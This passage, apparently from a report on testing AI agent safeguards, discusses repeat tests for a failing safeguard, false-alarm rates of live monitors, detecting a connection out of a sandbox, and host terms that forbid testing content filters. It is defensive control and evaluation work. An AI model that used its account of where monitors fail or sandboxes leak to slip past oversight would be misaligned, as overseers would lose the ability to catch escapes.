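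The firm can reduce false alarms by repeating a failed test with fresh prompts before it acts. Two false alarms in a row would happen only about once in ten years. But the firm would then notice a real fall to 85% in a given week only 66% of the time, compared with 81% for a single test. Restricting the agent while the second test runs limits the damage. A successful connection from the sandbox doesn't need a repeat test, because one connection is enough to show that there is a way out.

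False alarms are a worse problem for live monitors when real incidents are rare. At Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 simulations, a monitor that caught every incident and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other runs would raise 100 or more false alarms for each real one. Existing tools do much worse, because they also flag the simulated attacks. Anthropic's requirement that the monitor be given the scope of the exercise should help. Letting the monitor end runs automatically would also help, because a run stopped by mistake only has to be repeated, and people can review the flags afterwards without delaying anything.

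### Suppliers who forbid testing

Testing a safeguard by asking the model for help with an attack may break the host's terms of use, and the host could shut down the firm's whole product by suspending its account. Probing the sandbox's network may also breach the cloud company's terms. Suppliers have some reason for these rules, because they can't easily tell a customer's test from a real attack, and a careless test could disrupt other customers.

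The firm should ask the host for written permission before testing the filter. The host might allow tests from a separate account, but the firm would then have to confirm that requests from this account go through the same filter, with the same settings, as its customers' requests. Or the host could run the firm's prompts itself or let an independent auditor run them. In either case, the firm should choose the prompts and keep them secret until the day of the test, so that nobody can tune the filter to them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, recommends settling similar questions in advance through shared technical, procedural and contractual controls on outside evaluators' access to models.

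If the host refuses all of these and offers no other evidence, the firm should calculate its risk as though the filter did nothing. If the reviewers and sandbox work as first described, its estimate of the share of harmful requests that succeed rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The firm can use that difference to judge roughly how much more it should be willing to pay a host that allows testing.
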